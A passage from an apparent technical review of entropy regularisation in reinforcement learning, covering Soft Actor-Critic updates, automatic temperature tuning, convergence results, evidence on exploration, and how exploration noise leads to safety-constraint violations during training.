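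As in any softmax policy, the bad action keeps some probability. At α = 1 it is about one in 770, so an agent that faces the decision 1,000 times has a 73% chance of taking it at least once. Even with a perfect critic, these draws are optimal under the objective. The best policy that excludes the bad action scores 1.6444, counting entropy, and the best policy that includes it scores 1.6457. The first sliver of probability always pays for itself, because −log π grows without limit as π approaches zero. (This is a property of the usual Shannon entropy. Zhan and colleagues mention Tsallis entropy as an alternative that favours policies concentrated on fewer actions.)

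At α = 0.1 the chance is so small that no real agent would ever sample the action. But whether a temperature is low depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves α at 1, the agent behaves exactly as in the bottom row. The original version of SAC fixed the temperature at 1 and scaled the rewards instead.

### How SAC learns

With three actions and known values, one can compute the best policy directly. SAC has to approximate it with neural networks, usually for continuous actions. It stores past transitions in a replay buffer and separately trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂. It also keeps copies of them, Q̄₁ and Q̄₂, whose weights move slowly towards theirs. SAC repeats the following steps.

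1. **Act.** The program samples an action a from π(a|s), executes it and stores (s, a, r, s′) in the buffer.
2. **Update the critics.** It takes a batch of stored transitions. For each one it samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy in state s′ and computes the target y = r + γ[ min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]. Both critics then move their estimates for (s, a) towards y.
3. **Update the actor.** In each stored state it samples a new action a from the policy and changes the actor's parameters to reduce α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)).
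4. **Update the temperature.** It raises α if the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowers α if it is above.
5. **Update the copies.** It moves Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ a small way towards Q₁ and Q₂.

Step 2 is the soft Bellman equation with a single sample in place of the average. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.2 and the lower of the two copies gives 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × (6 − 0.24) = 6.18 if a′ is a typical action with a log-density of 1.2, and 1 + 0.9 × (6 + 0.6) = 6.94 if it is an unusual one with a log-density of −3. Over many samples, the extra terms inside the brackets average to α times the entropy of the policy in s′.

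SAC uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates because an actor trained to favour actions the critic rates highly will tend to find those it overestimates. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task with one critic, but that two made training significantly faster. The pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages the critics in the actor's update instead of taking the minimum.

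SAC can learn from old data because it draws a′ afresh. As Kleuker and colleagues explain, the current policy enters the target only at the next state, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the stored action. A target that follows several stored steps loses this property, because an older policy chose the later actions too. Researchers had also found the entropy terms awkward in such targets, and one group in 2021 kept only the last of them for stability. Kleuker and colleagues tested six critic designs in roughly 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. Multi-step targets computed from replayed data, with all the entropy terms and no correction for the age of the data, improved on standard SAC, most clearly in continuous control. So the one-step critic is more of a convention than a requirement of the maximum-entropy objective.

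The actor's update in step 3 moves the policy towards an ideal distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal distribution's normalising constant is intractable for continuous actions, but it is the same for every action in a given state, so it drops out of the gradient. Differentiating the critic with respect to the action also gives the direction in which to shift each sample, whereas the update in a basic actor-critic loop only makes the sampled action more or less likely.

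A squashed Gaussian actor can match the ideal distribution only roughly, so the three-action example applies only partly to SAC. The ideal policy would avoid a narrow band of dangerous actions even if there were good actions on both sides. A single Gaussian cannot leave such a gap, which is why the car heading for the tree had to settle on one side. In continuous control, the probability of a bad action therefore depends on the shape of the policy as well as on α and the critic's estimates.

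### Setting the temperature automatically

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks, and it also changes during training as the policy improves. In a follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues turned the problem round. The designer chooses how random the policy should be, and the algorithm finds the temperature that achieves it. Formally, the agent

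maximises expected reward subject to E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H̄,

where H̄ is the target entropy. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, a price that rises while the constraint is violated. The program minimises

J(α) = E[ −α ( log π(a|s) + H̄ ) ],

and its gradient with respect to α is the policy's average entropy minus the target. If the entropy is −9 nats, the target is −7 and the step size is 0.001, then α rises by 0.002.

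The constraint applies to the policy's entropy averaged over states. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy in every state because the policy should be free to explore where the best action is uncertain and to be nearly deterministic where it is clear. In practice, the average is over states in the replay buffer, some of which the current policy may no longer visit.

The standard target is H̄ = −dim(A), or minus one nat for each action dimension. The target can be negative because the actions are continuous. On a motor range from −1 to 1, the uniform distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a Gaussian has an entropy of −1 nat when its standard deviation is about 0.09, ignoring the squashing. So SAC's final "maximum-entropy" policy typically varies each motor command by only a few per cent of its range.

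When the policy's entropy is negative, the entropy term in the objective is on average a penalty. For an arm with seven joints and a policy at the target entropy of −7 nats, the penalty averages 7α per step. It makes no difference when every episode has the same length, but it gives the agent a small incentive to end episodes early if it can.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the automatic temperature with a fixed temperature that they had tuned separately for each simulated task. With five runs per task, they found that the automatic temperature did well on all the tasks without tuning. They evaluated SAC using its mean action instead of sampling, so the scores measure a different policy from the one that collected the data.

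An entropy target can be unsafe because it can force the policy to take a bad action. In the three-action example, suppose that this one decision is the whole task and the designer sets a target of 0.99 nats. Two actions alone give an entropy of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the policy must sometimes take the third action, however bad it is. If that action has a value of −5, the temperature settles at about 5 and the action has a probability of 13%. If the designer lowers the value to −500 to discourage it, the temperature rises to about 420 and the probability is still 13%. A target of 0.69 nats or less would have avoided the problem, since the two good actions could meet it by themselves.

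The same arithmetic applies to continuous actions. A distribution confined to a band of width w has an entropy of at most log w, so an entropy of −1 nat, the standard target for one action dimension, requires a band at least about 0.37 wide, or 18% of a motor's range. If the safe actions in some state span a narrower band, the policy cannot meet the target there without sometimes acting unsafely. It may still meet the target on average by being more random in other states, but the constraint does not favour this for safety's sake; only the rewards can, through the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that safety-critical applications may need a more conservative target or a separate safety layer, which seems right.

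### Faster convergence and a biased answer

Rewarding entropy also makes optimisation easier, at least in theory. For the softmax policies that theorists study, which have a separate score for every action in every state, the gradient of the ordinary return can become tiny long before the policy is good. The gradient for each score is proportional to the action's probability, so the best action's probability rises very slowly when it is close to zero. Zhan and colleagues cite a lower bound by Li and colleagues (2023), according to which softmax policy gradients can take time exponential in the number of states.

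The entropy term changes the shape of the objective. Mei and colleagues (2020) proved an inequality of the form

‖∇V_α‖² ≥ C α p² (V*_α − V_α),

where V_α is the value with entropy included, p is the smallest action probability in any state, and C depends on the discount factor, the number of states and the starting distribution. As long as p stays away from zero, the gradient can be small only if the policy is close to optimal. From this follows linear convergence, which means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with every iteration. Cen and colleagues proved linear convergence for the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures steps by how much they change the policy, at a rate almost independent of the number of states and actions.

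Zhan and colleagues extended this to a family of algorithms and many kinds of regulariser. Their method gets within ε of the optimal regularised action values in a number of iterations of the order of

(1 + ηα) / (ηα(1 − γ)) × log(1/ε),

where η is the learning rate. With γ = 0.99 and ηα = 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 200. With ηα = 0.01 it is 10,100, so a weak entropy term buys little speed unless the learning rate is large. Entropy isn't the only way to get a linear rate, either. Zhan and colleagues list several results that achieve it for the natural policy gradient without entropy, by adapting the learning rate or increasing it over time.

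The theorems of Mei and colleagues assume exact gradients, which are computed from the values of all actions, including those the agent has never tried. They therefore show that entropy helps an optimiser that already has this information, but not whether it helps an agent gather the information through exploration.

The price of the easier problem is that its solution is the wrong policy, or at any rate a slightly different one. The regularised value equals the ordinary value plus α times the discounted sum of entropies. Each entropy lies between 0 and log n, so the best regularised policy falls short of the best ordinary policy by at most

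α log n / (1 − γ).

With three actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bound is 11. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the loss could be substantial, but it is usually much smaller than the bound. In the three-action example, which has a single decision, the bound at α = 1 is 1.10 but the actual loss is 0.055. Lowering α towards the end of training shrinks the bias but also reduces the guaranteed speed.

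Practical actor-critic algorithms estimate both the gradient and the critic, and theory has been slower to cover them. The original SAC paper proved convergence for an idealised version that has a finite set of actions and evaluates each policy exactly. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (Suttle, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that an entropy-regularised actor-critic with a learned critic converges with probability one. The proof requires the critic to be linear in fixed features, and it guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient of the projected update vanishes but the policy may be far from optimal.

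Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) give much stronger bounds in *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*. If the critic is exact, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best regularised value grows only like log(1/ε). If the algorithm has to learn the critic, the number grows like 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁵ under the previous bound. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth then multiplies the samples needed by about 10 instead of 100,000.

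The fast rate follows from the formula for the best policy, which makes Q*(s,a) − α log π*(a|s) − V*(s) zero for every action. This quantity replaces the advantage in the actor's update, so once the policy is optimal, every sampled action produces an update of zero, and the noise disappears along with the error. With a learned critic, the remaining noise comes from the critic's mistakes. Consistent with this, in experiments on small grid worlds and randomly generated problems, with 50 runs each, agents did better the more often they updated the critic between actor updates (8, 16, 32 or 64 times), and agents with an exact critic did best.

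The theorem's assumptions are strong. States and actions must be finite, the policy must be a softmax with a separate score for each action in each state, and every state must be a possible starting state. The grid worlds in the experiments break this last condition because the agent always starts in the same corner. After each update, the algorithm also raises any action probability below a certain floor back up to the floor, which can be extremely small. For the smallest of the random problems, with four states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the formula gives a floor with more than five million zeros after the decimal point. The bound on the number of updates with an exact critic grows with the inverse cube of that floor, yet the experiments needed only 5,000 actor updates. The theorem therefore shows how the sample requirement grows as ε shrinks, but it can't be used to predict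 how long a particular agent must train.

Suttle and colleagues likewise assume that every action's probability stays above a positive minimum. Labbi and colleagues point out that this assumption would be contradictory without regularisation, because the agent would have to keep exploring while converging on a deterministic policy. With entropy in the objective, the assumption makes sense because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. Both convergence proofs therefore cover only agents that always have some chance of choosing each available action, including any fatal ones.

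## Does rewarding entropy make an agent explore better?

The usual case for rewarding entropy groups better exploration with faster optimisation and other benefits, although these are different effects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, says that entropy improves exploration, makes the policy more robust and smooths optimisation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) says only that entropy regularisation is believed to promote exploration, improve the loss surface and speed up convergence.

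"Entropy helps exploration" can mean that the agent tries the other actions enough before settling on one, that gradient ascent gets stuck less often because randomness smooths the objective function, or that the agent reaches states it has never seen. There is decent evidence for the first two effects, though the benefit varies a lot between tasks. There is much less evidence that entropy gets agents to new states, and in some very simple problems it can't do so in any reasonable time.

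### Delaying commitment

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an actor usually explores less as it learns. An entropy term limits this decline. Suppose a critic wrongly values the better of two actions at 1 less than the other. Without an entropy term, the probability of the better action keeps falling towards zero, so the agent has fewer and fewer chances to discover the mistake. With a temperature of 0.2, the probability settles at about 0.67%. The agent still tries the better action about once in every 150 visits to the state, which lets the critic correct its estimate. This works well if the agent visits the state often and one try is enough to show that the action is good.

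### Smoothing the landscape

A random policy also changes the function that the actor climbs. In a one-step task with a Gaussian policy, the expected reward at mean μ is the reward function smoothed by a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose a motor command has two good settings, with a reward of 0.5 at a = −1 and 1 at a = 1. The reward falls off around each as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the smoothed function still has two peaks, and an actor that starts at −1 stays there. At σ = 1, the two peaks merge into one at about μ = 0.73. The actor climbs to it from −1, and if σ then shrinks gradually, the actor ends up at the better setting.

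In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested entropy regularisation in a 5 × 5 grid world with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the exact gradient from the known rules of the grid. About 25% of random starting points still led to the smaller reward, but none did when the objective included an entropy term that decayed during training. The exact gradient takes account of every reward in the grid, so the entropy term cannot have helped the agent discover rewards. Instead, it changed the shape of the objective. Around the worse solution, the return was nearly flat and none of the sampled directions improved it. With entropy added, many directions increased the objective.

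They then turned to simulated robots, where they had to estimate the gradient from samples. To probe the landscape around a parameter vector θ, they picked a random direction d and measured how the return changed at θ + εd and θ − εd, for a small step ε. The difference between the two changes gives the slope in that direction, and their sum gives the curvature. They set σ by hand instead of adding an entropy term, and scored every policy with the noise switched off.

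On Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2d (a two-legged one), the best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, and the more random policies ended with average returns 2 to 8 times higher. One poor Hopper solution looked like a local optimum when σ was zero, with the return curving downwards in about 85% of the sampled directions. At σ = 1, nearly all of this curvature was indistinguishable from noise, and the return increased all the way along a straight line to a good solution. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, σ hardly affected the landscape or the final return.

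The results on Hopper and Walker2d are weaker evidence for smoothing than those on the grid world, because a larger σ also makes the agent try a wider range of actions, and either effect could explain the gains. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if a small σ hurt only because the agent explored too little, it should have hurt on HalfCheetah as well. That is suggestive, but HalfCheetah may just need less exploration. They used five runs per setting, which they say is too few for fine distinctions.

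### What happens when researchers remove the entropy term

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks while varying over 50 design choices. One group of experiments tested entropy bonuses, constraints that keep entropy above a threshold, and several penalties on how far the policy moves. They found no evidence that any of these helped significantly, except on HalfCheetah, where the entropy constraint helped most. The choice of threshold hardly mattered even there. They infer that the benefit came from the strong initial push towards randomness, before the algorithm had adjusted the constraint's weight.

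They suggest that an entropy term had no effect on the other tasks because they had already set up the initial policy so carefully that the term was redundant. The initial policy did matter in their experiments. Shrinking the weights of the actor's last layer, so that the first actions hardly depend on the state, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, where a higher value worked better.

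Andrychowicz and colleagues found that entropy helped only on HalfCheetah, which is the only task where Ahmed and colleagues found it made little difference. The two studies used different algorithms and networks, and scored different policies. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled actions during evaluation and averaged the scores over all of training. An entropy term that improved the mean action but left the policy noisy could therefore look useless in their results, while the scoring used by Ahmed and colleagues would have shown the full improvement.

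More recent ablations are smaller, and some favour entropy. *FERPO* (2026) compared an adaptive temperature with no entropy term on a simulated humanoid walking task, with eight runs each. The final return was 34.8 with entropy and 30.3 without, a clear difference for that task and algorithm given standard errors below 0.3. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that an entropy term in the actor's update helps prevent premature convergence, but that the best design depends on the task and even the code.

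Other changes to the algorithm can sometimes have the same effect as rewarding entropy. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) switched off all entropy terms in a set of agents that play Atari games. The standard version of SAC for discrete actions performed worse, but agents with different actor objectives still performed well. When these agents took ten optimisation steps per actor update instead of one, still without entropy terms, their policies stayed more random and performed much better.

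The original SAC paper, by Haarnoja and colleagues, also includes an ablation comparing SAC with a deterministic variant that did not maximise entropy. The variant's results differed far more from run to run. But the variant also used fixed exploration noise, while SAC learns its own, so the experiment supports the combination of learned noise and an entropy reward but provides little evidence about the effect of the entropy reward alone.

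SAC uses entropy in both the critic and the actor's update. The critic counts future entropy as reward, and this is the part that could draw an agent towards distant states. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, removed entropy from the critic and kept it in the actor's update. Over a large set of experiments, the simplified algorithm did as well as full SAC or better. This is evidence against the idea that SAC explores well because it seeks out future entropy. Yu and colleagues also found that the entropy reward sometimes obscured the task reward and made the policy too optimistic or too pessimistic, especially in tasks whose episodes can end early.

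Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found a related failure in control tasks that need precise actions. They accept that entropy aids exploration and robustness, but show that it can also steer learning away from the right solution. This may happen because the entropy bonus outweighs the extra reward for precision. Suppose a precise manoeuvre allows 2 nats less entropy than a sloppy one at each of 100 steps. At a temperature of 0.1 and without discounting, the precise manoeuvre must earn more than 20 extra units of reward to score higher under the objective.

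The entropy term isn't always the cause when SAC explores badly, though. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) studied a simulated arm that has to reach targets without periodic resets to a starting position, a setting in which SAC explores poorly. Removing the critic's part of the actor's objective and leaving only the entropy part worked better than the full objective for every entropy target tried except the default, so the entropy term on its own was not the cause of the poor exploration.

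### Random commands and varied behaviour

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on where the program measures entropy. SAC measures the entropy of the executed action, after squashing, whereas PPO implementations commonly measure the entropy of the Gaussian before squashing. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in PPO on a simulated walking task with 80 muscles. Each condition had three runs, all using the same squashed Gaussian policy.

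| Entropy term | Commands within 5% of a limit |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the Gaussian, before squashing | 71% |
| None | 30% |
| Entropy of the executed action | 19% |

The usual bonus keeps increasing σ until most samples are so far from zero that squashing turns them into nearly full activation or none. The policy is then extremely random by the measure that the bonus rewards, but the muscles mostly switch between two extremes. Measuring the entropy of the executed action removes this incentive and also pulls the mean towards the middle of the range. He and colleagues found the same ordering of the policies' mean actions on a second task, in which a simulated dog has to stand.

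The comparison shows that an entropy bonus can make a policy's executed actions less varied than they would be without one. However, it was not designed to measure exploration, and policies that use only extreme actions can do well on some tasks.

### Twenty correct moves in a row

All these results come from tasks where an agent moving at random soon receives some informative reward. Results are very different when the reward is far away.

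Suppose an agent moves through a chain of 20 states, with two possible actions in each. One action moves it forward in every state. The other sends it to a dead end, where it can still choose between the two actions until the 20-step episode ends, but neither has any effect. The only reward comes after 20 forward moves. An agent that chooses each action with equal probability at every step gets the reward with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

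Rewarding entropy doesn't help here, because the coin-flipping policy already has the highest possible entropy. The actor's gradient is also too small to help. If the reward is 1, the exact gradient for the score of the forward action is about 0.0000005 in each state, and an actor that estimates it from samples will nearly always get zero. *PC-PG* (2020) describes this as a general weakness of policy gradients, which often vanish when rewards are sparse and the policy doesn't already cover the relevant states.

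An entropy term can still keep the agent from becoming worse at exploring than a random policy. Suppose each forward move carries a small penalty. The agent experiences this penalty long before it finds the reward, so it learns to avoid moving forward. If the probability of a forward move drops to 0.4, the agent reaches the end about once in 91 million episodes. A strong enough entropy term keeps the probability close to 0.5, so the agent still reaches the end about once in a million episodes.

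The effect of the maximum-entropy objective depends on the details of the chain. If the wrong action ended the episode at once, moving forward would bring more choices and therefore more entropy. Without discounting, the best policy would then make each of the 21 possible episodes equally likely, and the agent would reach the end once in 21 episodes on average. It would get there because of the extra entropy, whether or not a reward lay at the end.

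Correlated noise helps in the original chain. An agent that flips one coin at the start of the episode and repeats the chosen action 20 times succeeds half the time, but only because the same action is right in every state. If the right action varied from state to state in an unknown pattern, repeating one action would fail every time. An agent that remembered which actions had led to the dead end could choose the other action in those states from then on. It would fall at most 20 times, so it would reach the reward by the 21st episode. This is directed exploration, in which the agent chooses actions because of what it has not yet tried.

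### Entropy does not track uncertainty

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, turned this weakness into a general argument against a popular framework that Levine (2018) had set out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine showed that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to a kind of probabilistic inference, and that the equivalence is exact if the environment is deterministic. This can make the policy's action probabilities look like the agent's beliefs about which action is best.

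O'Donoghue and colleagues reply that these probabilities are not beliefs of that kind. An agent that explores well must account for its epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data would remove. A softmax over estimated values ignores it. The softmax gives two actions with the same estimated value the same probability, even if the agent has tried one of them 10,000 times and the other never.

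The paper's simplest example has N actions and lasts for many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2's reward is also fixed, but the agent doesn't know whether it is +2 or −2, and considers both equally likely. Each of the remaining actions gives slightly less than 1. The sensible plan is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 2 or switch permanently to action 1 if it is −2. The agent loses nothing if the reward is 2 and loses 3 compared with action 1 if it is −2, so its average loss compared with always choosing the best action is 1.5.

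A softmax agent uses only the expected values of the actions, which are 0 for action 2 and about 1 for the others. With 100 actions and the remaining ones paying 0.999, it tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 2.2 million rounds at a temperature of 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that its total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, compared with an average loss of 2 for Thompson sampling, an old method that handles uncertainty explicitly. A Thompson sampling agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs at the start of each episode, then acts as though that world were real until the episode ends.

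They also tested the argument on DeepSea, a grid version of the chain in which every step towards the reward carries a small penalty. Soft Q-learning's solution time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while Thompson sampling could still solve large grids. Results were similar when small neural networks replaced the tables of values.

One reply is that such problems are rare in practice. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that entropy-based algorithms can do extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are easy to combine with neural networks. Simulated walking tasks are an example, because they reward forward speed at every step. SAC's success on such tasks is a good reason to use it there, but it is weak evidence that entropy solves hard exploration problems.

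A better reply is that the argument counts only against using entropy alone. O'Donoghue and colleagues' own remedy, K-learning, keeps the softmax policy and the soft value function. It adds a bonus of the form

σ²/(2α n(s,a))

to the estimated reward, where n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and σ here is a constant that reflects how uncertain the agent is at the start. It also changes the temperature α on a schedule. The bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data, so untried actions look attractive and familiar ones don't.

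Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, went further and made the entropy term itself depend on uncertainty. VAPOR-lite, their method for neural networks, weights each action's contribution to the entropy by the agent's estimated uncertainty about that action. It also adds a reward bonus for uncertainty. Once the agent knows a state well, both terms vanish, leaving only the ordinary reward.

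On 57 Atari games, with five runs each, VAPOR-lite matched the best performance of an actor-critic agent without entropy regularisation in about half as many frames. It matched the best performance of the same agent with a fixed entropy term in about two-thirds as many. The main comparison changes the reward bonus and the entropy weights together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

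An agent that seeks out uncertainty tries action 2 almost immediately. Seeking uncertainty is efficient if the worst outcome is losing 3 units of reward, but would be terrible if the worst outcome were destroying the robot.

### Entropy over visited states

Another way to get an agent to new places is to reward it for visiting many different states. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the state entropy is

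H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s).

State entropy and action entropy are very different in the chain. The coin-flipping policy has the maximum action entropy, 0.69 nats in every state, but it spends about 90% of its time in the dead end, so its state entropy is only 0.46 nats. A policy that always moves forward has zero action entropy but a state entropy of log 20, or about 3 nats.

In their convergence proof, Labbi and colleagues use regularisation to ensure that the agent tries every action often enough, but they assume that it visits every state often enough.

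Hazan and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, gave a procedure for maximising state entropy directly. It maintains a growing mixture of policies and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, which is larger for states that the mixture rarely visits.
3. Compute a policy that is nearly optimal for these rewards.
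4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight.

The gradient grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero, so Hazan and colleagues smooth the entropy, as *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains. On the chain, step 2 would give the far end a much larger reward than the beginning, and step 3 would send the agent to the far end. But step 3 assumes a planner that can work out how to reach a rarely visited state, which is a large part of the original problem.

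Estimating visits and planning both take a lot of computation. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids repeatedly running the policy to estimate its visits, and reports competitive exploration in deterministic grid worlds.

An agent can visit states evenly without learning what it doesn't know about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state task in which one initial action would reveal an unknown fact about the environment. Every policy that maximises state entropy instead goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. The paper also considers a similar five-state task with an objective closely related to SAC's, rewarding the entropy of both actions and next states. Among policies whose action probabilities depend only on the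 current state, the best under this objective uncover the fact with probability 1/3.

Their other examples show that rewards for rare or surprising observations can fail too, because a screen full of random digits stays surprising for ever. Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out, rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, favours every real improvement in exploration. Viteri and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures and analyse perfect maximisers of each objective, so the results don't show how often learning agents fail in these ways.

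An experiment with learning agents supports the same conclusion. *CIG* (2026) compared several exploration methods in six versions of MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. E3B, which rewards states that are new within the current episode, had the highest or nearly the highest state entropy in five of the six, yet it was among the least successful in all of them. *CIG*'s own method rewards the agent for reducing the uncertainty of its learned model of the environment. Its state entropy was lower than E3B's in every version, but it solved the most puzzles in five of the six.

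## How often does random exploration break a safety constraint during training?

A random policy can have a tiny chance of an accident at each step and still be almost certain to have one during training. If every step has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the probability of at least one violation in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If each step independently breaks the constraint with probability p, the chance of at least one violation in T steps is close to pT, as long as pT is well below 1. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 steps requires p to be below about one in 100,000. Simulated robots often train for ten million steps, which would require p to be below about one in a billion for the same 1% limit.

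In a real run, p changes with the state and the policy, and the probability of finishing without a violation is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… over all steps. An agent with p = 0.001 for its first 10,000 steps has a more than 99.99% chance of a violation in that phase, however cautious it becomes later.

### How far from danger must SAC stay?

SAC usually targets an entropy of −1 nat per action dimension. For example, a robot gripper might take commands between −1 and 1, where 0 holds a glass firmly and anything above 0.2 cracks it. The policy has learned to aim at 0. Ignoring the squashing, which matters little near the middle of the range, a Gaussian with an entropy of −1 nat has a standard deviation σ of about 0.089. The limit is then about 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, and 1.2% of samples cross it. In 1,000 steps, the gripper crosses the limit 12 times on average, and its chance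 of never crossing is about four in a million.

To keep the risk of breaking the limit below 1% per 1,000 steps, the policy's mean action has to be about 4.3 standard deviations from the limit, a margin of 0.38, or nearly a fifth of the whole range. The gripper's mean action would then have to be −0.18, and it might drop the glass.

Longer runs need little extra margin, because the tails of a Gaussian thin out quickly. Keeping the risk of a violation to 1% takes a margin of 0.46 over 100,000 steps and 0.53 over ten million. Extra dimensions don't add much either. Seven joints, each with its own limit, need a margin of about 0.42 for 1,000 steps. The difficulty is having enough room for margins of this size.

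Correlated noise makes crossings less frequent but longer. If the program holds each draw for 25 steps, 1,000 steps contain only 40 independent draws, and the chance of at least one crossing falls to 39%. The expected number of steps beyond the limit is still 12, because each crossing lasts 25 steps. Holding draws helps if the first crossing breaks the glass, but not if the danger is a motor that overheats under a sustained load.

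### Precision where it matters

SAC's entropy target is an average over states, so the policy can be precise around glasses if it is slightly more random elsewhere. If one state in ten involves a glass, the policy can have an entropy of −2 nats in those states and −0.89 nats in the others. Its standard deviation then falls from 0.089 to 0.033 in the glass states, which puts the limit 6.1 standard deviations away and makes the chance of crossing it about one in two billion per step. In the other states, the standard deviation rises to only about 0.10.

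Whether SAC learns to do this depends on the critic. At each step with a glass, narrowing the policy by one nat reduces the entropy bonus by α and the expected loss from cracking the glass by 1.2% of the penalty. With α = 0.1, narrowing improves the objective only if the penalty exceeds about 8 units of reward. Aiming further from the limit may reduce the risk with a smaller loss in the objective. If cracked glasses appear only in a separate cost signal that the critic doesn't use, nothing in the actor's objective discourages cracking them.

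A large penalty works only if other conditions are also met. The replay buffer has to contain some examples of cracked glasses, since otherwise the critic's values for commands above 0.2 are extrapolated from safe commands. The robot's observations have to distinguish a glass from a rubber ball, since otherwise the actor has to use the same σ for both. The critic also has to place the drop in value accurately, because a neural network that turns the sharp drop at 0.2 into a gradual one will underestimate the danger just beyond the limit.

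The objection is strongest late in training, after the critic has learned from enough accidents. With a 1.2% chance of cracking a glass at each step, the gripper cracks its first after about 80 steps on average, and training a critic usually takes more than one example.

### Noise, ignorance and indifference

In the gripper example, the policy aims at the right value and the noise causes the damage. An agent can also violate a constraint because it hasn't yet learned what is dangerous. A gripper that aims at 0.5 because it has never cracked a glass will crack every glass it holds, with or without noise. Lower entropy prevents accidents caused by noise but does little about this second kind, and may prolong them if the agent takes longer to find a better action.

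In a simulator, it is fairly easy to tell whether violations come from exploration noise or a bad policy. The researcher pauses training at intervals, copies some of the states the agent has visited, and runs the mode of the policy from them. If the violations disappear, noise was probably the cause, but if they remain, the policy itself is bad.

The two causes coincide at the start of training, because many programs begin with uniformly random actions. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) used 5,000 or 50,000 such steps for its SAC-based agents, depending on the task. A uniformly random gripper command exceeds the limit of 0.2 on 40% of steps, or about 2,000 times in 5,000 steps. The trained policy with σ = 0.089 would take about 160,000 steps to exceed it as often.

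An agent can also violate a constraint throughout training, and learn nothing from it, if the reward contains no information about the unsafe event. These violations are weak evidence about the risk of random exploration, but they make up much of the total that benchmarks record for unconstrained algorithms.

### Learning a constraint by breaking it

An accident often becomes unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 35 metres from a wall, no action can prevent a crash, so the mistake was made earlier. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. The agent has to learn which actions are viable, which is harder than recognising a crash.

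How much of this must the agent learn? Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, studied an agent that has a preferred policy and a learned constraint. In each state it takes the allowed action closest to the one it prefers. They proved that the agent behaves as safely as if it knew every viable action if, and only if, the learned constraint meets two conditions:

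- It allows the viable action closest to the preferred one.
- It forbids every unviable action that is at least as close to the preferred one. They call these actions the critical set.

On a mountain road, for instance, a car may need to steer between 10 and 40 degrees to the right, while its preferred policy steers only 5. The closest viable action is 10 degrees, and the critical set runs from 0 up to 10 degrees. The learned constraint must classify the actions in this range correctly. It could harmlessly misclassify 60 degrees as safe, because the car would never choose it.

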